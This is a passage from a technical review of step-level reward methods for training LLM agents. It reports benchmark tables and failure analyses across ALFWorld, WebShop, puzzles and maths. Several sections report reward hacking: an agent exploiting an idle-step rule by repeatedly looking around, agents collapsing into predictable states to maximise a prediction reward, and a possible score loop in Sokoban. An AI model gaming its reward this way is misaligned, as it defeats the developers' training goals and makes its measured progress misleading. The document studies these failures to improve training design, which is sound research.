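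| Base method | ALFWorld, seen rooms | ALFWorld, unseen rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% → 90.0% | 63.7% → 92.9% | 59.1% → 72.2% |
| GiGPO | 86.3% → 91.3% | 86.6% → 93.5% | 66.1% → 69.6% |
| GraphGPO | 88.6% → 94.0% | 88.3% → 93.6% | 73.8% → 75.9% |

The credit improves on GRPO in ALFWorld by 23.7 points in seen rooms (95% interval 17.3 to 30.3) and 29.2 points in unseen rooms (23.4 to 35.1). Both agents trained three times on the same sequences of games, and the intervals come from resampling the test games. The credit adds much less to GiGPO, so GiGPO's division of the outcome reward among steps already captures most of the improvement.

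Adding the credit to GRPO also cut returns to places the agent had already visited from 42.8% of its steps to 24.2%, and raised moves to new places from 14.0% to 37.5%. The rise in success is better evidence that the credit helped than these changes are, because the question includes instructions to approve of unsearched places and reject needless returns. GiGPO's agent was still quicker when it succeeded, taking 9.8 steps in seen rooms against 11.9 for GRPO with the credit.

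The paper tests agents on familiar chores in unseen rooms, but doesn't hold out any task types. The omission matters because Cheng and colleagues' hand-made step scores helped in new rooms but hardly at all on held-out task types.

The scoring took about ten seconds per iteration and cost under 20 dollars for an ALFWorld run. Runs with the credit finished sooner than GRPO runs on the same games because the agent learned to complete its tasks in fewer steps.

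### Two ways the credit went wrong

*Credit Assignment* tested whether the decision model was necessary by replacing its answers with a simple rule against idle steps. A step scored 0 if it had no effect, contained no valid command or repeated an earlier step with the same result. Every other step scored 1.

In the twelve-step mug rollout, this rule would mark down reopening the empty cabinet and trying to wash the mug from across the room. But it would approve the inventory check, because the environment returns an answer the agent hasn't seen before. Within eight updates, the trained agent exploited this by looking around, checking the inventory and examining objects more often, while commands with no effect became rarer than with the model's scores.

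The success rate of the agent trained with the rule rose briefly, then fell below that of plain GRPO. After 60 iterations, it solved 11.4% of tasks in seen rooms, compared with 37.1% for plain GRPO and 72.1% for the agent trained with the model's scores. The untrained model solved 7.6%. Each trained figure comes from one run, but the gaps are large.

This shows that a careless rule can ruin training, but not that the model's judgement is indispensable, because a rule that also gave zero for looking around would have closed the loophole. The kind of step explained 39% of the variation in the model's scores during early training, so a longer list of rules might achieve much of what the model's scoring does, though the paper doesn't test one.

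The other failure came from the model's own scores. An untrained agent in WebShop usually buys the wrong product, so purchases scored 0.08 on average, compared with 0.46 for searches and 0.20 for all steps. With a standard deviation of 0.2, an average purchase would get a normalized score of −0.6 and an average search +1.3. Training therefore pushed the agent away from buying anything, although it can't succeed without making a purchase. In a pilot run, purchases fell from 39 to 23 per 128 episodes within three iterations.

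The scores themselves may have been right, because most of those purchases were mistakes. The fault lay in comparing a purchase with a search. The corrected credit subtracts the average for steps of the same kind k in the group:

$$c=\frac{p-\mu_k}{\max(\sigma,\,0.1)}$$

An average purchase now gets zero credit, and a good one with an answer of 0.9 gets (0.9 − 0.08)/0.2, or +4.1. The credit can therefore be higher for one product than another, while the outcome reward determines whether buying is worthwhile.

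Even this version needed adjusting, because with a weight of 1 the agent learned to buy late. The paper uses a weight of 0.3 instead, and its WebShop question was selected from four candidate wordings. A developer can spot the original problem before training by checking whether the kinds of action needed to finish a task score below average. In ALFWorld these actions scored above average, which is why the simpler comparison worked there.

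### Rewards for correct predictions

Another idea is to reward an agent for predicting what its actions will do, but Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, found that this could destroy the agent's ability to do tasks. The reward is meant to help the agent learn how the environment works, and a program can check the predictions exactly.

The title refers to an old puzzle about why minds that try to avoid surprise don't stay in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens. Agents that seek surprise have the opposite problem, because random noise on a television can hold their attention forever.

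Wang trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters in ALFWorld. At each step, the agent predicted features of the next observation, such as its location and whether any objects would be visible. A program scored the prediction from 0 to 1, and the step earned

$$r_t=\lambda(\Phi_t-\Phi_{t-1})$$

where Φ_t is the prediction score and λ is 0.1. Over a whole rollout, these rewards add up to at most 0.1, while success earns 10.

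All three models collapsed, ending with perfect predictions, no successes and rollouts that used all 50 steps. The 4-billion-parameter agent had reached 34.4% success by step 25, but from step 85 onward it solved no tasks. Across different model sizes, group sizes and values of λ, eleven runs that kept this reward and GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation all collapsed.

The theorem about potential-based shaping doesn't apply to this formula, despite the similar form. Φ scores the agent's own predictions, so the agent can raise Φ without changing anything in the room.

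GRPO can turn small step rewards into large advantages. Wang explains that the trainer in Feng and colleagues' code standardises rewards over all the individual steps in a group. Suppose four failed rollouts contain 200 steps. Ten steps earn +0.1 for a better prediction, ten earn −0.1 for a worse one, and the others earn 0. The standard deviation is 0.032, so the better predictions get advantages of +3.2, larger than the +1.73 for a success when two of eight attempts succeed. If λ is 0.01 instead, the rewards and their standard deviation both shrink tenfold, so the advantages are still +3.2.

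Wang tried values of λ from 0.1 down to 0.01, and the largest advantages stayed between about 7 and 9, with no trend. In Wang's account, training on these advantages drew the agent towards predictable situations, where it succeeded less often. More groups then failed completely, which gave the predictions more influence. Once every prediction was right, the differences disappeared, and training no longer moved the agent out of those situations.

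The controls support this account. These figures are for the 4-billion-parameter model on 140 test games, with one training seed.

| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO, no prediction reward | 42.9% |
| With prediction reward | 0.7% |
| With prediction reward, all-failed groups removed | 40.7% |
| With prediction reward, no division by the standard deviation | 52.9% |
| No prediction reward, no division by the standard deviation | 57.9% |

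Removing either the all-failed groups or the division prevented the collapse. The prediction reward still didn't help, since the agent in the last row did at least as well without it.

Random rewards of similar size lowered success, but not to zero, which suggests the full collapse required a reward the agent could learn to increase. GiGPO collapsed with the prediction reward, but PPO and RLOO, which don't divide by a group's standard deviation, did not. In WebShop with a small catalogue, success was 1.0% with the prediction reward and 60.4% without it.

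Magnifying a small signal isn't always harmful. Cheng and colleagues' agent did well with step scores weighted at only 0.0001, and every standard GRPO run in Wang's study magnified the invalid-action penalty without collapsing. DM-PRM also gives full-sized credit in groups where every attempt failed, but its agent has to find or handle something useful to get much of it.

Wang also tried using the predictions as an extra training target instead of a reward. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 68.6% when it learned to write the correct predictions, 81.4% when Wang shuffled them among situations and 87.1% when the targets were random words. The extra training helped, but not because the predictions were informative. A study that credits a step signal with better results therefore needs a comparison run with an uninformative signal. *Credit Assignment* doesn't include a run with shuffled scores.

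### When a program knows the right move

Some tasks allow an exact check of every step. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores moves in three puzzles using programs that can solve them. In Sokoban, a search finds the shortest solution from the current position. Any move that begins a shortest solution scores +1, any other legal move scores 0, and an illegal or unreadable move scores −1. Similar programs score moves in Sudoku and Minesweeper.

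At each position, the agent writes four answers. Training compares their scores, and the environment carries out one of the best. In the table, VPR is this method, and the model is Qwen3-4B.

| Game | Untrained | GRPO | VPR | The solving program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 5.2% | 12.2% | 28.4% | 100% |
| Sudoku | 0.0% | 29.0% | 80.6% | 100% |
| Minesweeper | 0.2% | 4.2% | 32.6% | 78.6% |

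The program scores moves and also steers the agent through better positions during training. In Sokoban, a version without the four-way comparison or steering still reached 22.6%, so the scores account for much of the gain. The figures come from one trained model per method, and the methods used different total amounts of computation.

The agent could exploit even exact scores if it maximised their sum. It could step away from a shortest solution for 0, step back for +1, and repeat until the limit. Yuan and colleagues avoid this loop by crediting each action only with its own score, so stepping away always scores lower than a better move from the same position. They do not claim that the method leaves the best policy unchanged in general.

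Errors in the checks can sharply reduce success. When Yuan and colleagues swapped the scores of a random 20% of legal Sokoban moves, the success rate fell from 28.4% to 14.6%, barely above GRPO's. Swapping 40% gave 16.8%, so the damage didn't grow steadily with the error rate.

Yuan and colleagues also tested whether training on the games helped with other tasks. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on maths and all three games, then tested it in ALFWorld and WebShop. Success in ALFWorld was 16.1% with the step scores and 11.0% with outcome rewards for the games. In WebShop, the average score for partial matches was 42.0 with the step scores and 32.8 with outcome rewards, but the agents still rarely bought exactly the right product (1.3% and 0.6% of the time).

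Most agent tasks have no such solver. For customer-service tasks from τ²-Bench, Yuan and colleagues instead rewarded Qwen3-8B for matching the actions proposed by a stronger language model. Its success rate was 46.4% on held-out airline tasks and 55.3% on retail tasks, compared with 34.8% and 43.4% for GRPO. On telecom tasks, which neither agent trained on, the untrained model's success rate was 20.2%. Training with GRPO lowered it to 13.5%, while training with step rewards raised it to 22.5%.

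The stronger model was given the reference solution to each task, so its guidance contained information that the outcome reward didn't. Yuan and colleagues didn't compare their method with directly training the agent to imitate the actions the stronger model proposed.

### Problems that outcome rewards can't start on

Step rewards have their clearest advantage where success almost never happens. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, study this with maths and puzzles. They take one reference solution per problem and list the intermediate results it reaches, which they call reasoning points. If φ(s) is the number of points an attempt has reached, each part of the attempt earns the increase:

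$$\hat r_t=\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t)$$

Simply counting the points an attempt reaches could score a failed attempt above a successful one. If the reference solution has five points, including the answer, an attempt that reached four and then failed would earn 4, while an attempt that found the answer by another route might earn only 1. Fu and colleagues therefore count a point as reached if the attempt has reached everything that depends on it, so reaching the answer earns all five.

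This matches potential-based shaping until the end of the attempt. A failed attempt then keeps its points, whereas true shaping would cancel them, so a group in which every attempt failed can still produce a training signal. Fu and colleagues prove that the best policies are the same as under the outcome reward, provided some policy can reach the goal every time. If the agent doesn't have enough room to finish, its best policy is to collect points.

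Outcome rewards fail on long problems because the training signal becomes too weak. Suppose a solution has n points, and the agent reaches each with probability p once it has reached those it depends on. The signal-to-noise ratio of an update is then proportional to p^(n/2). Averaging over more attempts improves the ratio only with the square root of the number of attempts, so the number needed grows as p^(−n). If p is 0.5, ten extra points require about 1,000 times as many attempts. Crediting each part of the attempt for its own points avoids this exponential growth.

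The table shows where the advantage begins on generated maths problems. It gives Qwen3-1.7B's success rates, with problems ordered by the number of operations they require. The "judge" column gives results when training also used rewards from a Gemini model that checked whether each part of the reasoning was logically consistent.

| Operations | Untrained | Outcome reward | With judge | Points, credited to whole attempt | Points, credited to each part |
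|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13.4% | 68.4% | 32.9% | 75.8% | 65.2% |
| 16 | 5.6% | 8.4% | 7.5% | 33.4% | 41.5% |
| 24 | 5.6% | 9.1% | 8.0% | 8.9% | 19.1% |

With eight operations, the outcome reward worked well and the judge's rewards roughly halved success. An attempt can consist of correct statements that make no progress toward a solution, and a judge of correctness may reward it anyway. With 16 or 24 operations, the model learned little from the outcome reward, and rewarding progress along a known solution helped much more.

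Fu and colleagues then chose 382 competition problems that the model had failed in all 16 initial attempts. GRPO left success at 0.4%, while point matching raised it to 3.5%. The chance of at least one success in eight attempts rose from 2.3% to 14.8%. These rates are low, and the evaluation appears to use the training problems with a larger token limit. After training on a more ordinary set of problems, point matching scored 53.5% on AIME 2025 and GRPO scored 56.0%.

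Dividing by the standard deviation also hurt performance here. On the problems with 24 operations, it cut the success rate with point matching from 19.1% to 7.1%, lower than with the outcome reward alone. This fits Wang's warning, although the experiment did not involve an agent acting in an environment.

Agents could use the same idea wherever developers have a demonstration. For the mug task, the points might be finding the mug, holding it, cleaning it and putting it in the coffee machine. But nobody has shown that the gains on maths carry over to ALFWorld or AppWorld, where an agent can undo its progress, for example by putting the mug down in the wrong place.

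### Step rewards or more attempts

A step reward is most likely to help when nearly every group of attempts fails and the agent can't raise its score without getting closer to the goal. Sampling more attempts is a poor substitute in that case, because the number needed soon becomes impractical. It can work once the agent succeeds about one time in twenty, and the outcome reward is then the safer choice in one respect, because no judge or rule can distort it.

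A step reward is likely to mislead when the agent controls what is scored, as with its own predictions, or when the agent still performs the decisive step badly, as with purchases in WebShop. A judge can also do harm on tasks the agent already solves often, because the judge's mistakes then conflict with a reliable outcome reward.

The existing results weakly suggest that step scores can be the faster choice in ALFWorld. Yang and colleagues reached 84.9% success by sampling until groups had mixed results, but this took 10.5 extra hours. GRPO with DM-PRM reached 90.0% in less time than plain GRPO. The 5.1-point gap is no larger than the differences between papers' GRPO baselines, so it doesn't establish which method has the higher success rate.

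A direct test would give every agent the same budget, covering both GPU time and scoring. Each iteration could still start with 128 rollouts, split into either 16 tasks with eight attempts each or four tasks with 32 attempts each. Each split would run with and without step scores, and training would stop when the budget ran out. Other runs would shuffle the scores among steps of the same kind to check whether the information in them matters. All these runs would leave out the division by the standard deviation, and a smaller, separate set would keep it.

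The researchers would group the training tasks by the untrained model's success rate and test the agents on both familiar and held-out task types. If wider sampling matches step scores on tasks that started at about 5% success, developers could omit the scores for those tasks and avoid the risk of agents gaming them. If only the agents with real step scores learn the tasks that started near zero, and they keep their lead on the held-out types, the scores are worth using on hard tasks.
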